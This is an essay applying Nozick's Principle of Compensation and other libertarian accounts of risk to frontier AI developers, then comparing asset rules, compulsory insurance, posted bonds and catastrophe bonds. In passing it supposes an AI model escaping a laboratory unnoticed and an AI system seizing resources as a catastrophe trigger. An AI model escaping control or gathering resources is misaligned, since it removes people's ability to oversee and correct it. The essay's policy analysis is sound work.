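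The same reasoning applies to someone who cannot afford insurance. Suppose insurance costs $1,500 a year and a driver can spare only $500. If others forbid her to drive uninsured, they owe her compensation for the disadvantage, and the cheapest way to provide it may be to pay the remaining $1,000 of her premium. Similarly, in Nozick's account of the state, the protective agency that forbids people to enforce their own rights must offer them its services instead, below the normal price if necessary.

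Nozick did not think everyone who is stopped from doing something dangerous should be compensated. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on a stranger, the stranger may stop him and owes him nothing. The same goes for a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient process that might injure people living near the factory. Nozick first tried to separate these cases from the driver's by limiting compensation to important activities that almost everyone takes part in. But the same act can be described in many ways. Playing Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process is a dangerous way of earning a living, and almost everyone has fun and earns a living.

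He therefore looked at how the ban affects the person. A ban disadvantages people, in his sense, only if it leaves them badly placed compared with the normal situation, not merely worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose the dangerous process would earn the manufacturer $10m a year and a safe one would earn $7m. The ban costs him $3m a year, but he still has a profitable business, so his neighbours owe him no compensation. He cannot complain that everyone else may choose their most profitable option, because their options are not dangerous.

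Nozick also explained why the neighbours need not bargain with the manufacturer. Someone who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but neighbours who pay a manufacturer not to endanger them get only the safety they would have had if he had never existed. Nozick called such exchanges unproductive and saw no reason for the manufacturer to share in the benefit of his own restraint. If the neighbours would pay up to $5m a year to be rid of the danger, the manufacturer might bargain for between $3m and $5m, but he has no right to that sum.

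The rule requires much more compensation when a ban affects someone's whole life. In a later chapter Nozick considered locking up people who might be dangerous but have done nothing wrong. He thought the public could adequately compensate them only by building something like a guarded resort, perhaps one attractive enough that other people tried to get in. He also accepted that the manufacturer might deserve compensation if the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, though he called this supposition extravagant.

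Critics can object that if people have a right to forbid an act, they owe nothing for forbidding it, and if they have no such right, they should not forbid it. Nozick replied that people may have a right to forbid something on condition that they pay compensation. He later compared the principle to the resultant of two forces. The danger a person poses favours restraining him without compensation, and the chance that he would never hurt anyone favours compensating him in full. The comparison describes his conclusion but does not prove it. He conceded that he had left the principle "somewhat fuzzy" and had no theory of disadvantage.

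### Is an AI developer like the manufacturer or the driver?

A frontier developer closely resembles the manufacturer. Very few people train the most capable AI models. A company barred from starting a dangerous training run can usually go on selling its existing models, and its engineers can find other work. Even if the ban costs the company $10bn a year in profit, Nozick's principle does not require the public to compensate it for that loss.

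A ban might bankrupt a company like Anthropic, which would still owe money for computing power it could no longer use. But Nozick measured disadvantage against the normal situation, not against how rich people had expected to be. Most shareholders in a failed AI company would still be at least as well placed as other people. An employee who had put all her savings into the company's shares would have a better claim to compensation. So might ordinary users, if a ban stopped them from using AI systems that almost everyone else relied on at work, since they would be more like someone who may not drive in a country built around cars.

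The ban keeps a small developer with no savings or insurance out of one business, whereas the driver loses a normal part of life. Programmers can also usually do other work. If a founder had no other trade, those who imposed the ban would owe her enough to bring her back to the normal situation, which might mean a modest salary or the cost of retraining. They would not owe her the profits she hoped to make.

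The small developer's case illustrates a problem that Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, found in the principle. He imagined poor people who raise money from charitable donors to open a factory and escape poverty, but whose plan depends on the manufacturer's dangerous process. The neighbours could stop a rich owner without paying him. To stop the poor owners, they would have to pay them enough to end their disadvantage, which they probably could not afford. The neighbours would then have to live with the danger until the owners became prosperous, when they could ban the process without paying. Rabinowitz thought it absurd that the amount of risk people may impose on others should depend on how rich they are.

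The result is especially awkward for judgment-proof companies, because the company least able to pay its victims has the strongest claim to carry on or be paid to stop. The objection matters less for catastrophic risks, because compensation is small compared with the harm. If a start-up with 20 staff ran a 1% yearly risk of a $100bn accident, the public could pay each of them $150,000 a year to do something else. This would cost $3m a year and remove an expected harm of $1bn a year. The objection matters more for a modest danger to a few neighbours, who might be unable to raise the money.

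Rabinowitz also showed how a company might escape a ban by breaking itself up. Suppose one person owns several factories whose combined pollution is dangerous enough to ban. If he sells each factory to a different buyer, no single factory is dangerous enough to ban, so the neighbours face the same danger but can no longer stop it. Nozick had already recognized that when many acts are dangerous only in combination, no person or protective agency in a society without a government has the right to decide which may continue. Ten AI developers, each running a risk slightly below the limit, would present the same problem.

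### Handfield's defence of no-fault insurance

In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, the philosopher Toby Handfield tried to make the principle more precise and applied it to car accidents. He compared banning a risky act with paying the person not to do it. In his view, the compensation that the people at risk owe for a ban depends on what kind of deal that payment would have been.

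| Do those imposing the ban benefit from being able to make the deal? | Why the other person wants to act | Compensation they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, as a customer benefits from a shop | Any reason | The price the two sides would have agreed by bargaining |
| No, they gain only safety | For some reason besides being paid to stop | Enough to remove any disadvantage |
| No, they gain only safety | Only to be paid to stop | Nothing |

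When the deal would have benefited both sides, Handfield sees a strong presumption against a ban, because the only way to learn what price they would have agreed on is to let them bargain. An ordinary AI developer belongs in the middle row, since it trains models to sell them. A developer that threatened to release a dangerous model unless the public paid it would belong in the last row.

Handfield also concluded that Nozick must have measured disadvantage objectively, by what people in general lose under a ban and not by how much one person minds it. Some people might love hunting down those who have wronged them, but when Nozick's state forbids this, it offers them police and courts without compensating them for the lost excitement.

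He then used this reading to defend no-fault motor insurance, under which drivers give up the right to sue each other for careless driving and their own insurers pay for their injuries, whoever caused them. Roger Pilon had objected in 1976, drawing partly on Nozick, that such schemes take away victims' right to recover damages, free careless drivers from responsibility, and put the burden on innocent victims and their insurers. Victims may also receive less than a court would have awarded.

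Handfield answered that Nozick already lets the state replace people's right to enforce their own claims with a court system, so a no-fault scheme need only be as good a replacement as the courts are. Drivers in such a scheme can expect smaller payments, but they are nearly certain to receive something and do not have to prove who was at fault. If the scheme also saves enough on lawyers and judges, the average driver may be better off, though Handfield did not try to settle whether it does. He doubted that victims lose much by being unable to make the other driver pay. A careless driver who hits somebody may be no more blameworthy than one who misses by luck, and a scheme could charge both higher premiums.

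Handfield's defence depends heavily on comparing average drivers. A victim with unusually large losses could do much worse under the scheme, and Nozick's theory is supposed to protect individuals from losing out so that others can gain. Handfield admitted that he had no entirely satisfactory answer to someone who values the right to sue more than most people.

The defence is harder to apply to AI. Drivers endanger one another, so each gives up claims against others in return for protection from theirs. A frontier developer imposes a risk on millions of people who impose no comparable risk on it. They would give up the right to sue and get little in return, so Pilon's objection would be much stronger. Handfield warned that his argument might not extend even to workplace accidents or medical negligence.

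Nozick's state may forbid people to enforce their own rights, but those people may take compensation in money and decline the state's services. Handfield inferred that the state may not force everyone to pay for a no-fault scheme either, though he expected nearly all drivers to join. A rule that a company may not train a dangerous model without insurance is easier to reconcile with Nozick, because the company can avoid buying insurance by not training the model.

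### Warren's criticism

Jared Warren (2026), a philosopher sympathetic to the economist Murray Rothbard's anarchist libertarianism, thinks the Principle of Compensation is mistaken from the start. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, he prefers the view that crossing someone's boundary without consent is wrong except in a few unusual situations, such as an imminent catastrophe. Nozick added an exception for stopping people who are not attacking anyone but whose actions are risky, provided that those who stop them offer compensation. Warren argues that once rights can be overridden in such cases, no principle prevents further exceptions, and rights become one more item in a cost-benefit calculation.

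This criticism assumes that stopping the risk-taker crosses his boundary, which Nozick denied. If stopping him did cross a boundary, compensation would have to restore him to his position before the ban, and Nozick did not require that. If nobody has a right to impose a serious risk on others, stopping people from doing so takes away nothing they had a right to. But Warren has found a tension, because it is then unclear why the driver with epilepsy should receive any compensation.

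Warren also objects to how Nozick set the amount of compensation. The two sides do not bargain over it, and an adequate offer counts even if the other person refuses it. Libertarians who think that only voluntary exchange can establish a fair price will not accept this. The objection is stronger for losses such as a vocation than for a driver's taxi fares, which are easy to estimate.

Unknown risks raise a more serious difficulty in the case of AI. Nozick allowed his protective agency to forbid methods of justice that it knew to be unreliable or knew too little about. Following Rothbard, Warren thinks this would justify force against almost anyone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a ban on training would rest partly on ignorance.

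Nozick had some reason to put the burden of ignorance on the person who acts. Rabinowitz reports that, for Nozick, someone who knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition is met must first be in the best possible position to check that it is met. Under this rule, a developer that knows its model would cause serious harm without working safeguards would have to test them thoroughly before release. The rule is less helpful when the developer does not know what might go wrong.

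Warren would replace Nozick's approach to risk with a distinction between aggressive acts and acts that merely make a rights violation more likely. An armed robber trying to break into a house has committed an aggressive act, so the owner may use force at once without knowing whether the gun is loaded. Known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a robbery more likely, so nobody may use force against them for meeting. Warren concedes that this distinction would not obviously justify laws against drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. Training a frontier model is much more like a dangerous experiment than a break-in, so on Warren's approach it is doubtful whether anyone would be justified in stopping a developer in advance, even one that could never pay for the harm it might cause.

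## How do other libertarians treat risks that have not yet caused harm?

Nozick would let people stop a dangerous activity if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. Libertarians who reject that rule still have to say what neighbours may do about a danger before it hurts anyone. A reviewer of Nozick's book in Reason magazine asked what people may do about a machine that probably won't explode but might destroy the whole neighbourhood, and left readers to judge whether Nozick had found the right answer.

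Suppose a small chemical company has $1m in assets and takes every precaution a competent engineer would recommend. Its process still has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would do $500m of damage to the neighbours. Full insurance would cost $600,000 a year, which covers the expected loss of $500,000 and the insurer's expenses. The company has no insurance, and the neighbours want a law that makes it buy some or stop.

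### A right against every risk

The simplest answer is that the company violates its neighbours' rights by endangering them without their consent. The philosopher Peter Railton, a critic of natural-rights theories, argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that such rights would forbid far too much if they ruled out every risk imposed without consent. Anyone who drives a car or flies a plane would need permission from everybody who might get hurt, and a single refusal could stop them.

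Under this strict view, the neighbours could close the plant however much insurance the company had. An insurer would pay them after an accident, but buying a policy does not obtain their consent to the danger.

The economist David Friedman (1995) raises a similar problem in *The Machinery of Freedom*. (He is not the law student Ben Gil Friedman, who wants rival developers to share the cost of catastrophes.) He argues that a right against every risk would forbid ordinary life, and that a rule allowing risks below some probability looks arbitrary. If the limit is one in a million, it is hard to explain why a pilot may impose a risk slightly below it but not one slightly above. A limit on each act also lets small risks add up, so someone who performed a thousand acts just within it could expose a neighbour to a total risk of almost one in a thousand.

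### Rothbard's overt act

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Murray Rothbard avoids forbidding ordinary life by defining rights violations much more narrowly. He thought the law may use force only against someone who physically invades another person's body or justly owned property. A man who sells a better razor blade may ruin a rival's business, and a man who wins the woman his friend hoped to marry may make the friend miserable, but neither has invaded anything, so the law may not use force against them.

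People may also defend themselves against an invasion that is about to happen, but only after the aggressor has begun an overt act, such as pointing a gun at them rather than merely frowning. Rothbard quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who held that such an act must be "more than 'risky'" and must tend directly towards the crime.

The chemical company has done nothing of this kind. In most years its process hurts nobody. A law requiring insurance would threaten the company with force for operating uninsured, even though doing so does not invade anyone's property. By Rothbard's reasoning, the people enforcing the law would be the aggressors. He made the same argument about building codes, which impose costs on builders whose buildings have never collapsed. He concluded that every statute or regulation is illegitimate, because it forbids acts that are not overt aggression.

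Rothbard did not explicitly apply this conclusion to compulsory liability insurance. He came closest in a chapter about Nozick, available as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, where he wrote that nobody has the right to coerce others into reducing his own risks. He said people may protect themselves with insurance or with performance bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will do the job, but stressed that these arrangements are voluntary. His premises therefore commit him to rejecting a mandate.

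### Is waiting fair to the neighbours?

Nozick asked why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom, which is a serious objection to Rothbard's rule. If the plant explodes, the neighbours lose $500m because nobody could act in time. Rothbard replied that life is always risky, and that the law can only move a risk from one person to another. Making people wait for an overt act exposes them to attackers, but it also protects them from frightened neighbours who might strike first. He thought each person should bear the risks to his own body and property, and that no group may force another to assume its risks.

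But the neighbours can make the same complaint about the company, because it has exposed them to the dangers of its process. Rothbard's reply works only if endangering people does not count as forcing a risk on them, which is what he needed to prove.

Rothbard's exception for imminent attacks raises another difficulty, because a pointed gun is also only a risk, since the person holding it may be bluffing. Bad intentions don't distinguish it from other risks, because Rothbard thought people could be aggressors by mistake. He discussed an 1896 case in which a storekeeper, threatened by rioters, shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. An appeals court excused the storekeeper because his mistake was reasonable. Rothbard sided with the jury that had found for the policeman, and argued that the policeman would have been entitled to shoot first in self-defence.

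If an innocent mistake can justify force, neighbours could presumably break into a careful company's plant to stop an imminent explosion. The danger becomes great enough to justify force somewhere between that emergency and a yearly risk of one in a thousand. Rothbard's rule also has a threshold problem, because he gave no exact way to find that point.

A defender of Rothbard could say that imminence is mainly a matter of time. Once someone has raised a gun, the victim cannot safely wait any longer, but neighbours worried about an explosion next year can still move away, negotiate or insure themselves. The distinction is reasonable when people can see the danger coming. It protects people less against a sudden explosion, or an AI model that escapes from a laboratory unnoticed, because they may never have a moment when Rothbard would let them act.

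### Rothbard's fear of preventive force

Rothbard's best argument for waiting is that a state that could use force against risky behaviour could justify many other uses of force. He asked what would stop it from locking up all the young men in a group with a high crime rate and compensating them with playgrounds and job training. He said it could also ban alcohol, since drunk people commit more crimes, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice.

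This is a strong argument against detaining people for what they might do. An insurance mandate is much less intrusive because it applies only to companies that choose to run a dangerous process, and they can satisfy it by buying a policy. Still, a libertarian who accepts the mandate needs a principle that rules out the detention camp, and Nozick's offer of compensation did not satisfy Rothbard.

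Rothbard, following the libertarian writer Roy Childs, also denied that anyone could measure most risks. Both thought probabilities measurable only in cases like lotteries and roulette, where the same random event happens over and over. An AI catastrophe is very different from these cases. But insurers do sell cover to nuclear operators, who have had few serious accidents. Even if the insurers' prices are poor estimates of the risk, people can still trade in risks that they cannot measure as precisely as the odds in roulette.

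### Who would pay under Rothbard's rules?

Rothbard wanted anyone who invades another's property to pay for the damage, however careful he was. But he rejected vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, because he thought that only individuals act, not corporations. An employer would owe damages only if it had directed the wrongful act. Otherwise the victims of the explosion could sue only the individuals who caused it, which would make it much harder to collect. If ten such people could each spare $100,000 a year, they would need 500 years to pay $500m.

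The Libertarian Standard's *Corporate Personhood, Limited Liability, and Double Taxation* argues that libertarians have no grounds for making shareholders pay for other people's negligence either, and cites Rothbard among those who agree. On this view, limited liability is not a privilege that the state gives investors, so a company's owners need not buy insurance in return for it.

Rothbard also wanted victims to prove beyond a reasonable doubt who had injured them. Victims could sue together, but a class action could not bind anyone who had not agreed to it. He thought drivers, not car manufacturers, should be liable for exhaust fumes. By analogy, the victims of someone who used an AI model to make a virus could probably sue that person but not the developer.

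Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter, argues that these standards of proof would undo Rothbard's own ban on pollution. If a million people pollute at once, no victim can prove that any one of them caused an illness, so they can all pollute with impunity. Several AI developers whose models contributed to the same disaster might escape liability in the same way. Rothbard answered such complaints by saying that if proof is almost impossible, "we must assent uncomplainingly", because convicting people without proof would be worse.

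Rothbard suggested a partial solution. In his ideal society all roads would have private owners, who would be liable for fumes drifting from their roads and would therefore set pollution rules for the cars that used them. Similarly, a landlord who was liable for explosions on his land might refuse to rent it to a chemical company without insurance, which would protect the neighbours without a law. But this fits badly with Rothbard's rule that only the wrongdoer should pay, since the drivers produce the fumes. It also fails if the landlord cannot pay for the harm either.

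### Epstein's strict liability

The law professor Richard Epstein, whose work Rothbard drew on heavily, also defends strict liability. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), Epstein based responsibility on simple causal statements, such as "A hit B" or "A compelled B to hit C". He also included cases in which A creates a dangerous condition that injures B. Under this theory, the storekeeper who shot the policeman owes him damages unless the policeman had threatened him first. The chemical company would owe its neighbours $500m for the explosion, despite its precautions.

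Unlike Rothbard, Epstein thinks employers should pay for their employees' wrongs. He argues that an employer who gains from a worker's activities should also bear the losses, and that a corporation injures people when its employees do so in the course of their work. Rothbard replied that workers also gain, through wages, and he thought the real motive for suing employers was that they have more money. Under Epstein's rule the neighbours could collect the company's $1m but would still be $499m short.

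The threat of a lawsuit costs this judgment-proof company an average of only $1,000 a year, while the danger costs its neighbours an average of $500,000. Epstein's causal statements do not yet justify doing anything about the difference, because the company has not harmed anyone.

Epstein accepts some legal action before harm occurs. He defended keeping criminal law separate from tort partly because an attempted crime may fail without invading anyone's rights, and under tort law alone the would-be criminal might go free. Barnett answered that most failed attempts involve a smaller invasion, such as a would-be car thief's trespass, and that a victim who learns of an attempt can sue over the fear it caused. The law of attempts would not cover the chemical company anyway, because the company does not mean to do wrong.

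Epstein's views on environmental protection are more helpful to the neighbours. He thinks that private lawsuits provide most of the protection, but that cautious legislation can sometimes improve on them, provided the constitution guards against taking people's property without compensation. A company that could never pay its victims seems a good case for such legislation. An insurance mandate would not change the company's duty to pay for accidents, but it would ensure that victims could collect.

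A follower of Rothbard would object that the company owes nothing until an accident happens, so the mandate makes it provide security for a debt that may never exist. Tenants also pay deposits against damage they may never cause, but they agree to do so. Epstein's best reply is that the company never had a right to injure people without paying, so requiring proof that it can pay takes nothing that belongs to it, although the premium may still put it out of business.

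### Mack's three bands of risk

Mack usefully reads Nozick as sorting risky activities into three bands rather than using a single cut-off. People must tolerate activities that pose very little risk to their rights. They may stop highly dangerous activities without compensating anyone. They may also stop activities in between, but Nozick's Principle of Compensation requires them to compensate the people they stop for the resulting disadvantage.

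Mack illustrates the middle band with a dead tree on a neighbour's land that has a 10% chance of falling on your house in a storm. He suggests that the tree may not be dangerous enough to justify making the neighbour pay the whole cost of removal, but may still be more of a risk than you should have to put up with. You may therefore insist that the tree come down if you pay some or all of the cost.

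If the chemical plant falls in the middle band, its neighbours may require it to buy insurance but must help pay the premium. Mack emphasises that Nozick's minimal state sells protection to customers and taxes no one, so the money would come from the people who wanted to be protected. If 5,000 households paid half of the $600,000 premium, each would pay $60 a year. If the plant falls in the highest band, its neighbours could forbid it to operate without insurance and would not have to contribute to the premium.

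The tree is an imperfect comparison because it presumably died of natural causes, and as Rothbard noted, the common law did not generally make landowners responsible for natural hazards. The company created its hazard to make money, as an AI developer does, so the neighbours have less reason to share the cost of making it safe.

Friedman's objection to cut-offs also applies to the bands, since Mack's account gives no formula for where they begin and end. But a rule with vague boundaries can still give clear answers in many cases. Rights are supposed to let people live their own lives, and Mack has argued elsewhere that a set of rights that paralysed everybody would defeat that purpose. This explains why people may cook, drive and fly despite the small risks to others. It doesn't support a right to run an uninsured chemical plant, because most people can live well without running one.

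Mack also explains how Nozick dealt with risks that outsiders cannot judge. Nozick's dominant protective agency may demand evidence that a rival agency's methods are reliable. If the rival refuses, the dominant agency may treat those methods as too risky, even if they are safe, provided it pays compensation. A similar rule for companies would let neighbours demand to see a plant's safety records or insurance policy and restrict the plant if it refused. Such a right would be valuable for AI, because developers know far more about their models than the people they endanger.

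One objection is that every agency has the same right to inspect the others, so the largest prevails only because it is the strongest. Mack reports Nozick's reply that the strongest agency violates nobody's rights by using a right that all of them share. He compares the agency to the quicker of two people who see an abandoned $20 bill on the pavement. The comparison is unconvincing because the quicker person does not have to use force against the other.

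### Friedman's market for law

Friedman can accept that rights do not settle which risks are permissible. Reason's *The God of the Machinery*, a review of the first edition of his book, describes him as avoiding arguments based on rights. He would replace the state with private agencies that sell protection and bargain with one another over the law for disputes between their customers.

In this system, the agency representing the neighbours would negotiate with the agency representing the chemical company. Suppose the neighbours would pay $800,000 a year for a rule requiring insurance, and the company could buy that insurance for $600,000 a year. The company would pay at most $600,000 to avoid the rule, so the agencies would agree on it. If the neighbours valued the rule at only $500,000, the company could keep operating without insurance.

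A rights-based libertarian will object that people's protection then depends on what they can afford. A poor neighbourhood might have to live beside an uninsured plant that a rich one could keep away. Friedman expects bargaining to produce mostly libertarian law, because people will usually pay more to be left alone than others will pay to interfere with them. That is plausible for a law against taking drugs, since the user cares much more than his disapproving neighbours do. The argument doesn't settle disputes over dangerous processes, because both the company making chemicals and the neighbours in their houses want to be left alone.

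Bargaining over AI is even harder. A developer might endanger people all over the world, many of whom would not have an agency to negotiate for them. Each person's stake would also be small compared with the developer's, so an agency would have to collect from an enormous number of customers to outbid the developer.

### Which libertarians can accept compulsory insurance?

| Position | May the neighbours make the chemical company buy insurance? | View of compulsory cover |
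|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | No, not until an invasion has begun | Must reject it |
| Warren | Probably not, because the company has committed no aggressive act | Probably must reject it |
| Epstein | Probably, if legislation improves on lawsuits and takes no property without compensation | Can accept it |
| Nozick, as Mack explains him | Yes, if the risk is serious enough, though they may owe compensation | Can accept it |
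| Friedman | It depends on what the agencies agree | Does not settle the matter |

Warren's article is about the state and not AI, but his distinction between aggressive and merely risky acts puts him close to Rothbard.

Epstein's place in the table is less certain than Rothbard's. His theory of tort does not by itself support a mandate, so whether he can accept one depends on how willing he is to let legislation supplement lawsuits. A libertarian who shared his theory of tort but opposed all such legislation would have to side with Rothbard.

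The strict natural rights view that Railton criticised fits none of the three groups. Someone who held it would reject compulsory insurance as too permissive, because it lets a company endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

Even Rothbard would let people refuse to deal with an uninsured company. A landlord could demand a policy before renting out a building, and a cloud company could do the same before selling computing power to an AI developer. But these businesses would choose an amount of cover that protects themselves. The neighbours of a plant, or the millions of people an AI accident might injure, have no contract with the company through which they could demand more.

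## How would compulsory insurance or a bond work?

A law could make a developer prove in advance that it can pay the people it might injure. The law could require the developer to hold a minimum amount of assets, buy liability insurance, post a bond, or sell a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

In the $100bn example, the company worth $20bn skips the $300m precaution under strict liability, because halving its 1% yearly risk saves it only $100m a year in expected damages. An ideal insurance or bond requirement would make the company buy the precaution and leave the victims $100bn to collect. It would stop the activity only if the activity earned less than $800m a year, which is its cost to society with the precaution in place.

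### A minimum-asset rule

Under a minimum-asset rule, a company may not train a frontier model unless it has at least a set amount of assets. The owners put up the money and an auditor checks the accounts, but nobody has to inspect the company's safety. Victims sue after an accident, as they do now. If the law required $100bn, the company in the example would have to raise another $80bn from investors or stop training frontier models.

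Shavell studied this rule in a 2005 paper, using a model in which each injurer's wealth is fixed. In that model, the rule works only by excluding the poorest injurers, who would take the least care and have the least reason to consider whether the activity was worth its risk. It does not make the remaining injurers more careful.

He also showed that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Suppose the law requires $100bn and a company has $99bn. If allowed to operate, the company would buy the precaution, and its spending on care plus expected damages would be $795m a year, almost the true cost of $800m. It would operate when it shouldn't only if the activity earned between $795m and $800m a year, so society would lose at most $5m a year. But if the activity earned $2bn a year, shutting the company out would cost society $1.2bn a year.

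Shavell thought a higher requirement was justified because real companies can raise money, so fewer of them would have to stop. Owners who put in another $80bn would then have $100bn to lose, so their company would buy the precaution.

The rule is weaker on compensation, because nobody sets the money aside for victims. A company could meet it with data centres that would lose much of their value if an accident closed the business. The company might also have long contracts for computing power that do not count as debts until it breaks them. A $100bn rule would have let Anthropic continue in late 2026 but shut out almost every start-up.

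Shutting out everyone who cannot pay in full makes more sense if precautions reduce the size of accidents but not their likelihood. For example, a developer might limit how far an escaped model could spread. If this cut the harm from $100bn to $50bn, a company worth $20bn would still lose $20bn, so the precaution would save it nothing. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks Shavell's model for such precautions and finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy.

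### Compulsory liability insurance

Under most of the statutes Shavell examined, companies must buy only enough insurance to fill the gap between their own assets and the required amount. The company pays the premium, and the insurer pays out after a court award or settlement. Because the insurer's own money is at risk, it has a reason to inspect the company. The rule shuts out companies that cannot afford the premium or find an insurer willing to cover them.

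If the law required the company worth $20bn to be able to pay $100bn, it would need about $80bn of cover. That is four times the most cover Trout thinks any company has obtained, so the example shows how the mechanism works rather than what insurers would sell. An insurer that charged only its expected loss would charge $800m a year without the precaution and $400m with it. If the insurer can see whether the company takes the precaution, taking it saves the company $400m in premiums and $100m in its own expected loss. This $500m exceeds the $300m cost, so the company buys the precaution.

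If the insurer cannot see whether the company takes the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. It will charge $800m, because it can work out that the company has no reason to take care. The precaution then saves the company only $100m, the reduction in its own expected loss. If the policy covers the whole $100bn, the company bears none of the loss, so the precaution saves it nothing.

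| Insurance | Saved on the premium by taking the precaution | Saved on the company's own expected loss | Total saved each year | Does the company spend the $300m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100m | $100m | No |
| $80bn, insurer sees the precaution | $400m | $100m | $500m | Yes |
| $80bn, flat premium | None | $100m | $100m | No |
| $100bn, flat premium | None | None | None | No |

The flat premium does not make this company more careless, because it would have skipped the precaution anyway, but it can have that effect on a richer company. Without insurance, a company worth $70bn buys the precaution because it cuts the company's expected losses by $350m a year. If the law makes the company buy a full $100bn policy at a flat premium, the precaution saves it nothing. It drops the precaution, and the yearly chance of an accident doubles from 0.5% to 1%. If the law instead counts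 the company's assets towards the requirement, it needs only $30bn of cover. It still has almost $70bn to lose, so it keeps the precaution.

Shavell proved that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Both can keep the same people out of the activity, but only insurance makes the remaining injurers more careful than they would be with only their own wealth at stake. If insurers cannot observe care, insurance makes injurers less careful, and either requirement may be better.

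In one of his examples, an accident does $100 of harm, and a precaution costing $2.49 cuts the chance of it from 15% to 10%. Half the people have $20 and half have $50. The precaution is just worthwhile for those with $50, because it saves them $2.50 on average. A rule requiring $50 in assets keeps out the poorer half, and the richer half still take the precaution. An insurance rule strict enough to keep out the poorer half also makes the richer half buy cover. The premium leaves them with less than $50 to lose, so they stop taking the precaution. This effect would be slight for an AI developer, and a smaller danger than too much cover, because the premium would be small compared with the developer's assets. In the AI developer example, the premium is $800m out of $20bn.

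Compulsory insurance works better than an asset rule when care makes little difference and the main question is who should take part. In another of Shavell's examples, the chance of a $100 accident is 10% whatever anyone does, so each person's taking part costs society $10 on average. Most people would gain $5 from the activity and some would gain $15. An asset rule has to require $50 to deter those who would gain $5, but it also excludes people with less than $50 who would gain $15. Compulsory insurance charges each person $10, so only those who would gain $15 take part, and anyone with $10 can afford it.

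The $100bn company shows the same advantage. If its activity earns $600m a year, it goes ahead when uninsured because it expects to pay only $200m in damages. With $80bn of cover at a flat premium, it would pay $800m in premiums on top of the $200m, so it would stop. The premium therefore prevents an activity that costs society more than it earns, even though the insurers know nothing about the company's precautions. But the same premium would also stop a company earning $900m, whose activity would be worth allowing if it took the precaution.

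Shavell's model is about individuals, and he thought companies differ in two ways. First, a company can borrow against its future profits to pay a premium, while a driver cannot pay one with the pleasure of driving, so a premium is less likely to stop a company from doing something worthwhile. Full cover is therefore desirable for companies if insurers can observe how much care they take. Second, companies may harm their own customers, who can consider the danger when deciding what to buy. Shavell thought compulsory cover tends to do more harm than good in that case. His argument supports compulsory cover for harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, more than for harm to customers, such as faulty advice to a paying user.

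### A posted bond

If the company must post a bond, it hands over $80bn in advance to someone who holds it for possible victims. After an accident, a court orders payment from the bond, and the victims do not have to compete with the company's other creditors or depend on an insurer that might dispute the claim. Nobody needs to inspect the company either. If its owners put up the $80bn, they have $100bn to lose, so it buys the precaution for the same reason as a company that could pay in full.

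A bond is expensive because money held for victims has to stay in safe investments such as government debt. Suppose investors expect a 9% return on money they put into the company, and government debt pays 4%. On $80bn, the difference costs the company $4bn a year, which is four times the average harm the accident would do without the precaution. With $300m for the precaution and $500m of expected damages, the activity would have to earn $4.8bn a year to be worth running. An activity that earned $2bn a year would benefit society, but the company would not run it if it had to post the bond.

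The cost of a bond depends on its size, not on the risk. If the yearly chance of the accident were one in a million, an insurer whose price equalled its expected loss would charge $80,000 for $80bn of cover, but the bond would still cost $4bn. Bonds are therefore particularly unsuitable for rare catastrophes. Insurers can offer cover more cheaply because the same money backs many policies.

A company could instead pay a bank to guarantee the $80bn. The bank would lose money if the company went bankrupt after an accident, so it would either demand security, which brings back most of the cost, or inspect the company and charge a fee based on the risk, much as an insurer would.

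### A catastrophe bond

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for frontier developers. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors such as hedge funds and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which is like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

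The developer's coupon would depend on a safety index compiled by independent assessors. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already do some of this work by testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Safer developers would pay less, so the index would serve the same purpose as an insurer's inspection. Investors would also want published risk data and outside audits before buying the bonds. Under the proposal, regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a developer's licence. This would shut out developers that investors would not cover at a price the developers could afford.

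How a policy or bond defines a catastrophe affects who is paid and how quickly. If payment depends on a court's award, it will usually go to the right people, but they may wait years for it. If it depends on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, it can be quick, but an event might meet the definition and hurt nobody, or kill thousands without meeting it. Basing payment on total losses across the industry avoids the question of whose model was to blame, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. *AI Frontiers* favours a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it.

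Investors want much more than their expected loss to take on a poorly understood risk. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m would support bonds of $350m to $500m. The market might later reach $3bn to $5bn, which would cover at most 5% of the harm from a $100bn accident.

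At the same multiples, $80bn of bonds in the worked example would cost the company $4bn to $5.6bn a year, or half that if it took the precaution. It would therefore gain at least $2bn a year by taking the precaution, provided the index recorded it. But the coupon alone would be more than twice the activity's cost to society, so these bonds, like a posted bond, could end activities worth keeping.

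An AI catastrophe would probably also lower the price of technology shares, which hurricanes rarely do, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their shares at once. *AI Frontiers* suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies, and that a failure to sell the bonds would warn that the risk is higher than developers have assumed. It might equally mean that investors don't know how large the risk is.

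### Why would an insurer make a developer safer?

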